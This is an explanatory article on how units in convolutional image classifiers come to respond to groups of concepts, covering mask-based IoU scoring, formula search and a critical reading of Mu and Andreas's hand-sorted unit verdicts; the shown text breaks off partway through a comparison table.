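# Units in image classifiers that respond to groups of concepts: grouping by word meaning and by appearance

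## Units, concepts and two ways of belonging together

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort". Many are convolutional neural networks, which process the image in a series of layers, each containing dozens or hundreds of units. A unit often gives high values for something people have a name for, such as trees or heads. Some units give high values for several named things, and these often seem to belong together, as sink, toilet and bathtub do. They may belong together because they are of one kind or because they look alike. It is hard to tell which explains a given unit, because things of one kind usually look alike.

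### What a unit computes

In a convolutional layer, a filter (a small block of learned weights) slides over the output of the layer below. At each position, the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds the products to get one number. The numbers from all positions form a grid called the activation map. A unit, also called a neuron, is one channel of the layer, meaning one filter and its map.

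The maps grow coarser towards the end of the network. In the network studied in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), the first layer has 96 units with maps of 55 by 55 positions, and the fifth convolutional layer has 256 units with maps of 13 by 13. Each position in a later map also depends on more of the image. After the last pooling step, which shrinks the maps again, one position could in theory depend on a square 195 pixels wide. The researchers covered small patches of each image in turn, recorded how the activation changed, and found that the area that mattered was only about 72 pixels wide on average.

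Researchers enlarge this coarse map to the size of the image by interpolation and keep only its highest values, so that they can compare it with the objects in the photograph. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) gave each unit $u$ its own threshold $T_u$, chosen so that $P(a_u > T_u) = 0.005$, where $a_u$ is the activation at a position and the probability is taken over all positions in all images. The pixels above the threshold make up the unit's mask. "This unit responds to sinks" therefore means that the top 0.5% of the unit's values fall largely on sinks. It does not specify what the lower values correspond to.

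In many networks the last convolutional layer feeds the class scores almost directly. The network averages each unit's map over all positions, giving $\bar a_u$, and computes the score for class $c$ as

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_u w_{c,u}\,\bar a_u ,$$

with learned weights $w_{c,u}$ and a constant $b_c$. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) ranked units by these weights and found that units for sofas, tables and fireplaces matter for the class "living room". Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested the importance of units by switching them off. They set four of the 512 units in one layer to zero, and the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. The four units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

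This arrangement suggests how a group might form. Training adjusts the weights until the scores are right, and a scene classifier's only labels are names of scenes. If a unit has a large positive weight towards "bathroom", the score improves when the unit responds to sinks, toilets and bathtubs. The unit could therefore come to respond to all three because they are found in the same room, even if they have little else in common.

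### From object detectors to groups

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained their network on 2.4 million images from 205 scene categories, with no object labels. They then had crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk look at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit. The workers described the common theme in their own words and marked the regions that did not fit it. Many units late in the network responded to objects. Fifteen responded to buildings and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. So even a unit named after an object category may respond mainly to objects in that category that look a certain way.

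Three years later Bau and colleagues automated the naming. Their method compares a unit's mask with the marked pixels of every concept in a fixed inventory and labels the unit with the concept that overlaps best. This made it possible to label many more units, but only with concepts from the inventory. For one unit in a middle layer, a person had written "horizontal lines" and the method returned "crosswalk". The label alone doesn't show whether the unit responded to crosswalks as objects or to the appearance of horizontal lines. In the last convolutional layer, among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written.

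The same work also gave a reason to study single units. When the researchers mixed the 256 units of a layer by a random rotation, which leaves the information in the layer intact, the number of distinct concepts that matched a channel fell by 80%. This is evidence against an older view that any random mixture of units would be as easy to interpret as the units themselves.

A unit could match several concepts, but Bau and colleagues counted only the top match for each unit. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their network was a ResNet-18, a standard architecture, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used these formulas to examine, in a sample of 128 units, whether a unit with several concepts had learned one abstraction or several unrelated things.

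### Where the concepts come from

A concept, in this work, is a named thing or property whose pixels somebody has marked in a set of images. In 2017, Bau and colleagues merged five existing sets into one called Broden, for "broadly and densely labeled". It contains 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Every pixel has a colour name and can carry other labels too. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels cat, leg and black. The leg label is not more specific because Broden drops distinctions such as left and front.

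Mu and Andreas used the part of Broden that comes from ADE20K, a collection of annotated everyday scenes. This gave them 1,105 concepts of four types: scenes, objects, parts and colours. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) explain in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* that a single expert outlined and named everything in about 25,000 images, adding new names as needed to a dictionary that grew to 3,169. Parts can have parts of their own, so a rim belongs to a wheel and the wheel to a car. Broden keeps only names with at least ten sample images.

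Even one careful annotator is not perfectly consistent. When the same person annotated 61 of the images again six months later, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label. For 6.0% of the pixels, the annotator chose a different name for the object, such as "truck" instead of "car" for a large car, or "tree" instead of "palm tree". A unit described as "car OR truck" may therefore combine two names for the same vehicles rather than two distinct concepts.

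An object label covers only the object's pixels, but a scene label covers the whole image. Every pixel of a photograph labelled "bedroom" counts as bedroom, including the window and the lamp, so the formula "bed AND bedroom" picks out the beds in bedroom photographs. When a scene name stands alone in a formula, the formula doesn't show which object in those photographs activated the unit.

### Related in meaning

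The usual reference for relations between word meanings is WordNet, a lexical database that a group at Princeton University began in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes its building block as the synonym set, a list of words that can express one meaning. Links connect the sets, and the most useful link here is "is a kind of". A maple is a kind of tree and a tree is a kind of plant, so tree is a hypernym of maple, and plant is a hypernym of both. A word y counts as a hypernym of x if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a kind of y". The relation runs only one way and is transitive, so the sets form a hierarchy.

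Stanford's *bunk_bed* page, from a catalogue of household object models, shows the chain from bed up through bedroom furniture and furniture to furnishing. The current release of ADE20K supplies the WordNet definition and hierarchy for its object categories, according to the repository page *ADE20K Dataset*, so anyone can look up where the members of a group meet. They will almost always meet somewhere, since even a toilet and a bus are both artefacts. How far up they meet is what matters, and there is no natural cutoff. Miller and colleagues also treat similarity of meaning as a matter of degree.

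Such a hierarchy leaves out the relation between "bed" and "pillow", because a pillow is not a kind of bed and few people would call it furniture. The words are related because people use the things together and keep them in the same room. Some units also group the two concepts. For example, when Mu and Andreas limited formulas to three concepts, "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)" was the best description of four units.

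Words can be related because they name the same kind of thing, or because they name things that share a use or place. Some groups are related in only one of these ways, so whether a group counts as coherent depends on which ways are allowed. Mu and Andreas call a group lexically coherent if its words are semantically related, and they do not restrict this to kinds, since one of their examples is words related to bathrooms. Bed and pillow pass under this definition. They would fail a strict "is a kind of" test, or pass only under a hypernym so broad that it would admit nearly anything.

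### Alike in look

A group is perceptually coherent if its members share a visible property, such as a colour, a texture, a shape or a direction of lines, in the regions that the mask covers. The whole objects need not look alike. For example, Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and concluded that the unit responds to vertical rails, which all three have.

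Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search could only return things that have them, and a person had to look at the pictures to see the common property. Sometimes Broden does have a label for the property. For another unit in the same paper, the best single concept is "red", but when three concepts are allowed, the formula becomes "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring". The longer formula overlaps better with the unit's mask but makes the common property, redness, harder to see.

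Things of the same kind tend to look alike because, in WordNet, a more specific concept inherits the features of its hypernym, and many of those features are visible. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues ranked objects by the parts they have in common and found that the nearest neighbours of a chair are armchairs, sofas and stools, which share rails, legs and seat bases with it. A unit that responded only to legs below a flat seat would therefore have a list of seating furniture as its formula, which would make it appear to have learned the category.

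### Four verdicts on a group

Crossing the two questions gives four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | Names related in meaning? | Members alike in look? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning and look | yes | yes | sink, toilet, bathtub |
| Look only | no | yes | cradle, bus, fire escape |
| Meaning only | yes | no | car door, cabinet door, building door |
| Neither | no | no | bookcase, fire station |

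"Sink OR toilet OR bathtub" is the best three-concept formula for three units in Mu and Andreas's network. All three objects are bathroom fixtures, and all are commonly white, smooth and hollow. The group is therefore classed as "meaning and look", but this doesn't establish why the units respond to it. They may respond to white curved surfaces, to fixtures of any colour and shape, or to anything that tends to appear in bathroom photographs. Two other units have the formula "sink OR toilet OR countertop". A countertop is flat and is not a plumbing fixture, so this formula fits the shared-room explanation slightly better, though two units are weak evidence.

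"Look only" is the easiest verdict to defend because the concepts in such a group have so little in common besides appearance. Once someone has noticed that the cradle, the bus and the fire escape all have rails, no other explanation for the grouping is obvious.

The example of grouping by meaning alone comes from the annotations, not from a unit. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind ADE20K, points out that the name "door" covers car doors, cabinet doors and building doors, which look different and serve similar purposes. Mu and Andreas's sorting has no category for a unit that groups concepts this way. They describe every lexically coherent group they found as a perceptual abstraction as well, and their remaining classes are abstractions without lexical coherence, specializations (such as water that is not blue) and unrelated mixtures. Such a unit is possible even though a classifier receives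 only pixels, because a unit can add up several different patterns from the layer below, one for each kind of door. Its response would then track the category with no single visible property behind it. Experiments would have to determine whether training produces such units.

A unit is polysemantic if some of its concepts are related neither by word meaning nor by appearance. Its other concepts may well be related. For example, Mu and Andreas describe a unit with the formula "bookcase OR fire station OR book", in which "bookcase" and "book" clearly belong together but "fire station" seems unrelated to either.

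"Neither" is also the least secure of the four verdicts, because it depends on someone failing to see a connection. "Fire station" is a scene label, so the formula does not show which part of those photographs activates the unit. The ten-concept formula for the same unit adds "garage door". Large panelled doors and full bookshelves both contain rows of rectangles, and the unit may respond to those. Mu and Andreas judged it polysemantic, and they may be right, but a more patient viewer or a richer list of concepts could reveal a shared appearance, which would move the unit to "look only".

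## Finding the concepts a unit responds to

In the 2020 work, a search program selects the concepts in each group, and any judgment about a group depends on that selection. The program compares only the positions of pixels. It uses no information about word meanings or about which objects look alike, so any apparent relation among a group's concepts is a by-product of the overlap score.

### From activation map to mask

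Mu and Andreas searched for formulas for the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a set of 1.6 million photographs of scenes. For this architecture's usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, each unit's activation map has only 7 by 7 positions, while the annotations label individual pixels.

The program first enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest map values, with closer values counting for more. The enlarged map is smooth and has no detail finer than the original grid, in which each cell covers about 2% of the image. A mask made this way is a rounded patch that spills over the edges of small objects, even if the unit responds only to those objects.

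The program then applies the 0.5% threshold to the whole image set at once, so the area the mask covers varies greatly from image to image. For example, if the mask covers a tenth of each image where it appears, it appears in only one image out of twenty.

### Scoring one concept

The next step compares the mask $M$ with the marked pixels $C$ of a concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

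The intersection and union are each counted over all images together. Suppose the mask has 1,000 pixels, the concept "sink" has 600, and they share 200. The union is then 1,400 pixels, and the IoU is 200/1,400, or about 0.14. The program computes the IoU for each of the 1,105 concepts and uses the highest-scoring concept as the unit's one-concept label.

Bau and colleagues, who introduced this procedure, counted a unit as a detector of a concept if the IoU was above 0.04. An unrelated concept would score far lower. If its pixels fell inside the mask 0.5% of the time, the same rate as any other pixels, its IoU would be below 0.005 whatever its size. The IoU is also a lower bound on both the fraction of the mask that lies on the concept and the fraction of the concept that lies in the mask, so with a score of 0.14, both are at least 14%.

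### Building longer formulas

A formula also picks out a set of pixels, so the same score applies to it. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels not labelled blue.

There are far too many formulas to try them all. With 1,105 concepts and the three connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, there are about 12 billion formulas of length 3, and at length 10 the number exceeds $10^{34}$. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which works as follows:

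1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept in the inventory, using each connective in turn. This gives up to 33,150 candidates.
3. Score the candidates and keep the ten best.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

The beam width is ten. A wider beam keeps more formulas that score poorly at first but might score well once another concept is added.

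The published worked example is unit 483, for which "water" alone has an IoU of 0.14 and "river" has 0.08. Combining them as "water OR river" raises the IoU only to 0.15, because the river pixels outside the mask enlarge the union. In the last step, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reaches 0.16.

The program always attaches the next concept to the whole formula so far, so a formula may need to exclude the same concept twice. The formula for unit 3 starts with auditoriums and theatres and contains "AND NOT ceiling" twice. The first removes the ceilings of the rooms already in the formula. Later "lecture room" is added, a scene label that covers whole photographs and so brings in new ceilings, which the last step removes. The formula also excludes most floors. This leaves roughly the middle of each picture, where a screen would usually be, and Mu and Andreas named this unit "screens". Its IoU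 rises from 0.094 with one concept to 0.230 with ten.

When the maximum formula length is raised from 1 to 10, the mean IoU over all 512 units rises from 0.059 to 0.099, an increase of 68%. Mu and Andreas report that the increase is statistically significant ($p = 2 \times 10^{-9}$). The test is not very informative, because a higher maximum gives the program more formulas to choose from, and it can still choose a shorter one (unit 30 ends with six concepts). The size of the increase is more informative, though it is probably somewhat inflated because the program chooses and scores each formula on the same images.

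Longer formulas can show that a unit responds to a broader group of concepts than its one-concept label suggests. Unit 106, for example, is labelled "bullring" but responds to sports fields in general. The one-concept label has an IoU of 0.05, which rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court, and excludes football fields and railings.

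Longer formulas also make the units look more different. At length 1, fifteen units share the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels belong to a single unit. This rises to 97% at length 3, and at length 10 no two units share a formula. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that the units are specialised. But some of the increase occurs because there are billions of possible formulas, so two units that behave almost identically can easily get formulas that differ in one concept.

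### How size limits the score

Let the mask cover a share $a$ of all pixels and the concept a share $c$, and let $x$ be the share that they have in common. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two areas, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. So

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{x}{a + c - x} \le \frac{\min(a, c)}{\max(a, c)}.$$

Here $a$ is always 0.5%. A concept that covers 0.05% of the pixels can reach an IoU of at most 0.1, even if the mask includes all its pixels. A concept that covers 5% has the same maximum, even if the whole mask lies on it. Only concepts or formulas with a total area near 0.5% can score high.

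This puts colours at a disadvantage. Every pixel has exactly one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 9.1% of the pixels and can score at most 0.055. A unit that responded only to such a colour would barely pass the 0.04 cut-off.

Scene names can match the mask's area much more closely. Each of the 468 scenes covers whole photographs, so the average scene takes up about 0.2% of the pixels, and two or three together have roughly the area of the mask. This is probably one reason lists of scenes are so common among the published formulas.

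A list of smaller things can outscore the widespread property that they share. The best single concept for unit 32 is "red", which scores 0.045, but "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" scores 0.058. A colour of average size could not score that high for any unit, though red may cover less than the average colour, in which case its maximum score is higher.

### What a concept needs in order to join

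Suppose a formula has $x$ pixels inside the mask, and the formula and the mask together cover $u$ pixels, so that the IoU is $x/u$. Another concept joins with OR. It brings $p$ new pixels inside the mask and $q$ new pixels outside it, where "new" means that the formula did not already cover them. The $p$ pixels don't enlarge the union, because the mask is already part of it. The score therefore changes to

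$$\frac{x + p}{u + q}, \qquad \text{which exceeds } \frac{x}{u} \text{ exactly when } \frac{p}{q} > \frac{x}{u}.$$

In words, the concept raises the IoU if its new pixels inside the mask, divided by its new pixels outside, exceed the current IoU.

Suppose a mask has 1,000 pixels and the formula "sink" has 66 pixels inside the mask and 100 outside. The IoU is 66/1,100, or 0.06. Adding "toilet", which has 100 pixels, 8 of them inside the mask, raises the IoU to 74/1,192, or 0.062, so "toilet" joins the formula even though 92% of its pixels are outside the mask. If only 5 of its pixels were inside, the IoU would fall to 0.059.

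At an IoU of 0.06, about the average for one-concept labels, a concept qualifies if roughly 6% of its new pixels are inside the mask. The chance rate is 0.5%, so the threshold is about eleven times chance, and few concepts unrelated to the unit will meet it. But the threshold is much lower than most readers will assume when they see a concept named in a formula.

Conversely, removing pixels with AND NOT raises the IoU if the ratio of removed pixels inside the mask to those outside it is below the current IoU. The IoU was 0.15 when the program added "AND NOT blue" to unit 483's formula, so the change would have improved the score even with up to 13% of the blue water inside the mask, 26 times the chance rate. The formula therefore shows that the unit responds less to blue water than to other water, not that it ignores blue water. The same caution applies to "except football fields" in the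 description of unit 106.

### Why the search produces groups

If a unit responds to several small things, none of them covers enough area to score high alone, and adding each further one that passes the 6% mark raises the IoU. The program builds the list the same way whether the things share a category, an appearance or nothing at all, so the list alone doesn't show why they are on it.

Some groups may contain concepts to which the unit doesn't respond. The mask is a rounded patch built from a coarse grid, so a patch centred on a sink will usually cover some of the countertop too. If this happens often enough to put 6% of all countertop pixels inside the mask, "countertop" can appear in the formula. This overlap could explain the countertop in "sink OR toilet OR countertop". It could also explain some of the formulas that contain both pillows and beds, since pillows lie on beds. Groups of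 things from the same place are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, at least where the things touch.

Rare scenes are another weak point. If a scene has only ten sample images, the fewest Broden allows, and the mask fills 60% of one image and none of the other nine, the mask covers 6% of the scene's pixels. That one image can be enough to put the scene in the formula.

The required share of a concept's new pixels inside the mask also rises with the IoU. It is about 15% at an IoU of 0.17, which unit 106 reaches, but only 2% at 0.02. Unit 35's formula starts with "beach" at an IoU of 0.019 and reaches 0.039 with ten concepts: beach, tent, caravan, hovel, bayou, manufactured home, watering hole, oasis, excavation and junkyard. Mu and Andreas judged this unit polysemantic. It may be, but concepts can enter a low-scoring formula on weak evidence, so a unit that responds to something outside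 the inventory would also be expected to produce a miscellaneous list.

### Finding the best formula with certainty

Beam search can discard the first part of the best formula before adding the concepts that would make it score well. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) describes a search that finds it without scoring every candidate.

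The method relies on estimates that take little computation. For each concept, the program counts pixels inside and outside the mask, separating those with one label from those with several. Pixels with a single label cause no uncertainty, because joining two concepts with OR keeps all of them and joining them with AND removes all of them. For pixels with several labels, the counts give only a range. If 40 such pixels in an image lie inside the mask, and 30 of them belong to concept A and 20 to concept B, then "A OR B" covers between 30 and 40 of them and "A AND B" covers between 10 and 20.

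The program uses these ranges to calculate a ceiling and a floor for every partial formula. No extension of the formula can exceed the ceiling, and its extensions are certain to reach the floor. The program takes the formula with the highest ceiling from a queue, extends it with every concept and connective, and calculates the ceilings and floors of the results. It discards any formula whose ceiling is below the highest floor found so far. This never discards the best formula, because a ceiling is never too low. When a complete formula reaches the top of the queue, the program computes its exact IoU. The search ends when the queue is empty.

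La Rosa and Gilpin tested this on 50 units of a ResNet trained on Places365. They used formulas of up to three concepts, drawn from the 1,198 in Broden, which gives about 15 billion possible formulas. For each unit, the program estimated the IoU of about 128 million formulas and computed the exact IoU of only 47 on average. This took 96 minutes per unit, about as long as ordinary beam search on the same machine. The estimates can also speed up beam search, which then takes about two minutes per unit and returns the same formulas.

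Beam search with a width of 5 returned a formula that differed from the optimal one for 9% of the units in the ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. Some of these differences are ties. In 17% of the ResNet cases, the two formulas have the same IoU and contain the same concepts in a different arrangement, so beam search missed the highest IoU for only about 7% of the ResNet's units.

Two formulas that tie can still suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits only outside dining rooms. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which doesn't restrict where the ball pits are. Both formulas cover the same pixels because the image set contains no ball pits in dining rooms.

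Among the units where the formulas differ, the mean IoU rises only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet, from 0.046 to 0.049 in the AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. The DenseNet has the highest rate of misses, but many of its affected units match their formulas so poorly that even the best formula would hardly describe them.

As far as this comparison shows, the 2020 scores hold up fairly well, but the groups are less stable. The table gives five of the first nine ResNet units for which the two searches disagreed.

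| Unit | Beam search, width 5 | IoU | Optimal formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
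| 70 | bed OR ball pit OR pillow | 0.0610 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 |

For unit 56, the beam search missed the optimal formula, "(table OR chair) AND dining room". The program can build this formula only by extending "table OR chair". Tables and chairs also appear in offices, kitchens and restaurants, so that pair covers many pixels outside the mask and probably scored too low to stay in the beam. The program returned a formula that includes "lamp" instead. A reader would find that formula a slightly odd mixture, while the optimal one clearly describes dining furniture.

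For unit 39, the change is in the opposite direction, from concepts related in meaning (bed and pillow) to unrelated ones (pillow, pool table and swimming pool). The second list fits better by 0.003. Mu and Andreas had already found it with their beam of ten, so a wider beam does find some of the lists that a narrower one misses. The wider beam didn't help with unit 30, where they had found the same three rooms as the narrower beam. Raising the limit to ten concepts increased the IoU only to 0.089, and the optimal formula scores higher with three concepts, all of which were in their inventory. They had named the unit "porches", which fits dining tables badly.

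Nobody has measured the miss rate for the ten-concept formulas that Mu and Andreas sorted. Their wider beam should lower it, but there are more than $10^{24}$ times as many possible formulas. The guarantee also covers only formulas that grow by one concept at a time and use no concept twice. The search excludes formulas such as "(bed AND bedroom) OR (sink AND bathroom)".

Knowing that a formula has the highest IoU also doesn't help much when other formulas score almost the same. For unit 41, the IoUs of the beam and optimal formulas differ by 0.0004. In the beam formula, meat and butcher's shops look like a group related by meaning, though rubble doesn't fit. The optimal formula contains pink mountains, which suggests that the unit responds to a colour. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge that formulas with quite different concepts can have similar scores, and propose returning every formula that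 scores within a set distance of the best, although this would give people more to read for each unit.

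## Sorting units by hand: the 2020 count and its published examples

After the search had given every unit a formula, Mu and Andreas checked by hand whether the concepts in the formulas belonged together. They drew 128 of the 512 units at random, read each unit's ten-concept formula, and inspected the unit. They judged that 88 of the 128 (69%) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic.

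### The count

They then divided the 88 meaningful units into three classes. In 50 of them, the concepts looked alike and their names were related in meaning. In 28, the concepts looked alike but their names were "not obviously semantically related". The remaining 10 were specializations, which respond to a narrower version of some concept.

The paper gives these as percentages of the 88 units, which exclude the polysemantic ones. The largest class makes up 57% of those 88, or 39% of all 128 units.

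| Verdict | Units | Share of the 88 | Share of all 128 | Sampling error on the share of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related names and shared look | 50 | 57% | 39% | ±8 points |
| Shared look only | 28 | 32% | 22% | ±7 points |
| Specialization | 10 | 11% | 8% | ±5 points |
| Polysemantic | 40 | – | 31% | ±8 points |

(The paper prints 12% for the specializations, but 10 out of 88 is 11.4%.)

The sampling error in the last column is the usual 95% margin for a share $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ units:

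$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

For 50 out of 88 units, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the share in the whole layer could plausibly be from 46% to 67%. The margin shrinks to about 9 points after correcting for the sample being a quarter of the layer. Either way, the range includes 50%, so the count doesn't establish that most of the layer's meaningful units have related names. The count is better evidence that units with both properties outnumber units with only a shared look. If the two classes were equally common, a split as uneven as 50 to 28 would occur only about once in 80 samples.

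These margins cover only sampling error. They assume that every verdict is correct, or at least that another person would have reached the same one.

### The first forty units

Readers can check some of the verdicts in the appendix. For each of units 0 to 39, Mu and Andreas print the formulas with up to one, three and ten concepts, a few images, and a heading with the verdict and a short summary, such as "perceptual only: red things". They say they did not pick the examples. Units in a trained network are numbered arbitrarily, so the first forty should be about as representative as forty drawn at random.

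| Verdict | Units | Summaries, with unit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Related names and shared look | 15 | bars/surfaces (0), windows/shelves (1), islands/grass/water (2), screens (3), domes (6), fields of plants (7), plants (8), cases (19), houses/decks (20), bridges, possibly over water (22), aqueducts (26), Mediterranean houses (28), house facades (29), porches (30), landscapes/horizons (33) |
| Shared look only | 12 | debris (5), fences/horizontal lines (14), beds (15), flat areas (17), vertical/perspective lines (23), empty corridors (25), dome-like things (27), red things (32), complex white structures (36), empty halls/rooms (37), things on grass (38), flat surfaces (39) |
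| Specialization | 0 | |
| Polysemantic | 13 | columns/chandeliers (4), grass/balls/other (9), mountains/highway (10), people/others (11), dining rooms/fire escapes/others (12), islands/canopies/others (13), gyms/windmills/other (16), rocks/forests/other (18), bookcases/fire stations (21), beds/fireplaces/other (24), pool tables/others (31), beds and shelves (34), water/other structures (35) |

The shares are 37.5% for units with both properties, 30% for units with only a shared look, and 32.5% for polysemantic units. Each is close enough to the main count that chance could explain the difference.

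The absence of specializations is harder to explain. If 8% of the layer's units were specializations, forty units would contain about three, and the chance of finding none would be about 3%. Chance could explain the absence, but so could the definition. Mu and Andreas define a specialization as a unit whose formula has the form "one formula AND NOT another". Of the forty ten-concept formulas, 24 meet that definition because their last step is an AND NOT. Unit 7's formula, for example, is "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field OR vineyard AND NOT hedge", and its verdict is related names and shared look.

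Mu and Andreas probably reserved the class for units in which the exclusion seemed to be the main point. Their two examples are unit 483, for water that is not blue, and unit 432, with the formula "attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed". If so, the person sorting has to judge how notable an exclusion must be. The scores help little with this, because the search adds an exclusion even when it raises IoU only slightly.

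### Groups held together by arches, lines and colours

Unit 26, "aqueducts", is among the more convincing examples of a group related by both meaning and appearance. Its formula joins aqueduct, viaduct, cloister, bandstand, arch, water tower, arcade and arcades with OR. Aqueduct and viaduct each appear twice, probably because the inventory has separate labels for the object and the scene. The IoU rises from 0.042 for "aqueduct" alone to 0.097 for the full formula. Aqueducts and viaducts are both bridges, and most of the other names refer to arches or to places that have them. But the third concept added was cloister, a covered walk in a monastery, which has arches but is not a bridge. Bandstands and water towers are not arches, though both typically stand on posts with gaps between them. Appearance therefore explains more of the list than meaning does, even though the unit counts towards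 both.

For unit 22, "bridges, possibly over water", the names include both structures (bridge, rope bridge, footbridge and aqueduct) and features of the land (river, creek, gulch, sandbar and mountain path). The two sets are related only because people build bridges over rivers and gulches. The group is lexically coherent if sharing a place is enough, but not if everything in it must be the same kind of thing. Mu and Andreas were unsure about the water, as the "possibly" in their summary shows. The unit may respond to bridges alone, even though its best single concept is "river", because a coarse mask centred on a bridge would also cover some of the river below.

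Unit 14 has the verdict "perceptual only" and the summary "fences/horizontal lines". Its formula contains boxing ring, corral, indoor bleachers, fence, military hut, wrestling ring, bakery kitchen, barnyard, parking garage and horse. Some of these concepts are related in meaning, since corrals, fences, barnyards and horses belong on a farm, and boxing rings, wrestling rings and bleachers belong in an arena. The two groups are linked by appearance, because the ropes of a boxing ring, the rails of a corral and the rows of bleachers all form horizontal lines. Horses don't have horizontal lines, but they may have entered the formula because they often stand behind fences. If so, the formula includes a concept that the unit doesn't itself respond to.

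The summary for unit 32, "red things", has better support because the search itself returned "red" as the best single concept. Unit 32 is the only one of the twelve "perceptual only" units whose one-concept label is a visual property. Its ten-concept formula does not contain "red". The formula lists fire stations, bullrings, boxing rings, throne rooms, telephone booths, circus tents, rings, joss houses (Chinese temples) and buses, and excludes grandstands. Without the one-concept label, a person would have had to notice the colour in the images.

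A person did have to do this for unit 36, summarised as "complex white structures". Its three-concept formula is "boat OR ship OR aircraft carrier", which would be an easy case of related names. The ten-concept version adds lighthouse, cannon, workshop, pier, roller coaster, water tower and dam, and raises the IoU from 0.062 to 0.082. The unit is classed as "perceptual only", yet boats, ships, aircraft carriers, lighthouses, piers and dams all belong in or beside water, the same sort of relation that makes the bathroom fixtures a lexical group. White is one of the colours in the inventory but appears in none of the three formulas, so the evidence for whiteness has to come from the images. The missing colour counts only slightly against the summary, since a colour covers too many pixels to score well.

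### Beds and water

It is easy to overstate the groups about sleeping and about water, because the short formulas look tidier than the longer ones used for the sorting. The paper lists the formulas that several units share, which Mu and Andreas promised to do after a reviewer asked which concepts recur. At length 3, the ten listed formulas cover 23 of the 512 units. The most common is "pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)", with four units, followed by a formula for sinks, toilets and bathtubs, with three. Formulas shared by two units include "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", "greenhouse OR vegetable garden OR herb garden", "pool table OR arcade machine OR slot machine" and "pool table OR golf course OR fairway".

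The last of these could be a group for games or for flat green surfaces, and the formula doesn't show which. The paper doesn't report how this unit was sorted, or how the four units about pillows and beds were. None of those four is among the first forty, and their formulas all differ by length 10. The repetition shows that several units respond to bedding in bedrooms, but not that the sorting put any of them in the class with related names.

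The verdicts the paper does give for bed units are less clear-cut. Unit 34, "beds and shelves", starts with "child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel", all places where people sleep. The ten-concept formula adds cushion, pantry and pillow, and excludes wardrobes, doors, carpets and attics. Mu and Andreas judged the unit polysemantic, presumably because of the pantry. But it might be responding to a shared appearance, since bunk beds and pantry shelves both consist of stacked horizontal boards. The formula also fits badly, with an IoU of 0.034, so a concept needs only about 3% of its new pixels inside the mask to be added.

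Unit 15, "beds", and unit 39, "flat surfaces", both have the verdict "perceptual only". Unit 39's formula includes pillows, cushions and an eiderdown alongside pool tables and swimming pools. Unit 24, "beds/fireplaces/other", is polysemantic. Its formula doesn't mention beds; the concepts it includes are fireplace, buffet, pulpit and microwave. The beds in that summary must come from the images, so the sorting relied on more than the words in the formulas.

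The water units also differ from one another. The formula for unit 2, "islands/grass/water", includes sea, marsh, lake, island, bayou, golf course, bog and watering hole, and the unit counts as having both related names and a shared look. The formula for unit 35, "water/other structures", also includes bayou and watering hole, along with tents, caravans and a junkyard. That unit is polysemantic, and its formula fits badly.

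Mu and Andreas do not call any of the units they illustrate "sleeping furniture" or "water structures", though these names would be natural summaries of some of the groups. The closest headings are the ones just given, and most of them do not have the verdict that such names would suggest.

### Similar formulas with different verdicts

Units 3 and 17 provide a direct test of the sorting, because their formulas are nearly the same.

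| | Unit 3 | Unit 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in both formulas | auditorium, cinema, theatre stage, silver screen, conference centre | auditorium, cinema, theatre stage, silver screen, conference centre |
| Other concepts included | blackboard, lecture room | courtroom |
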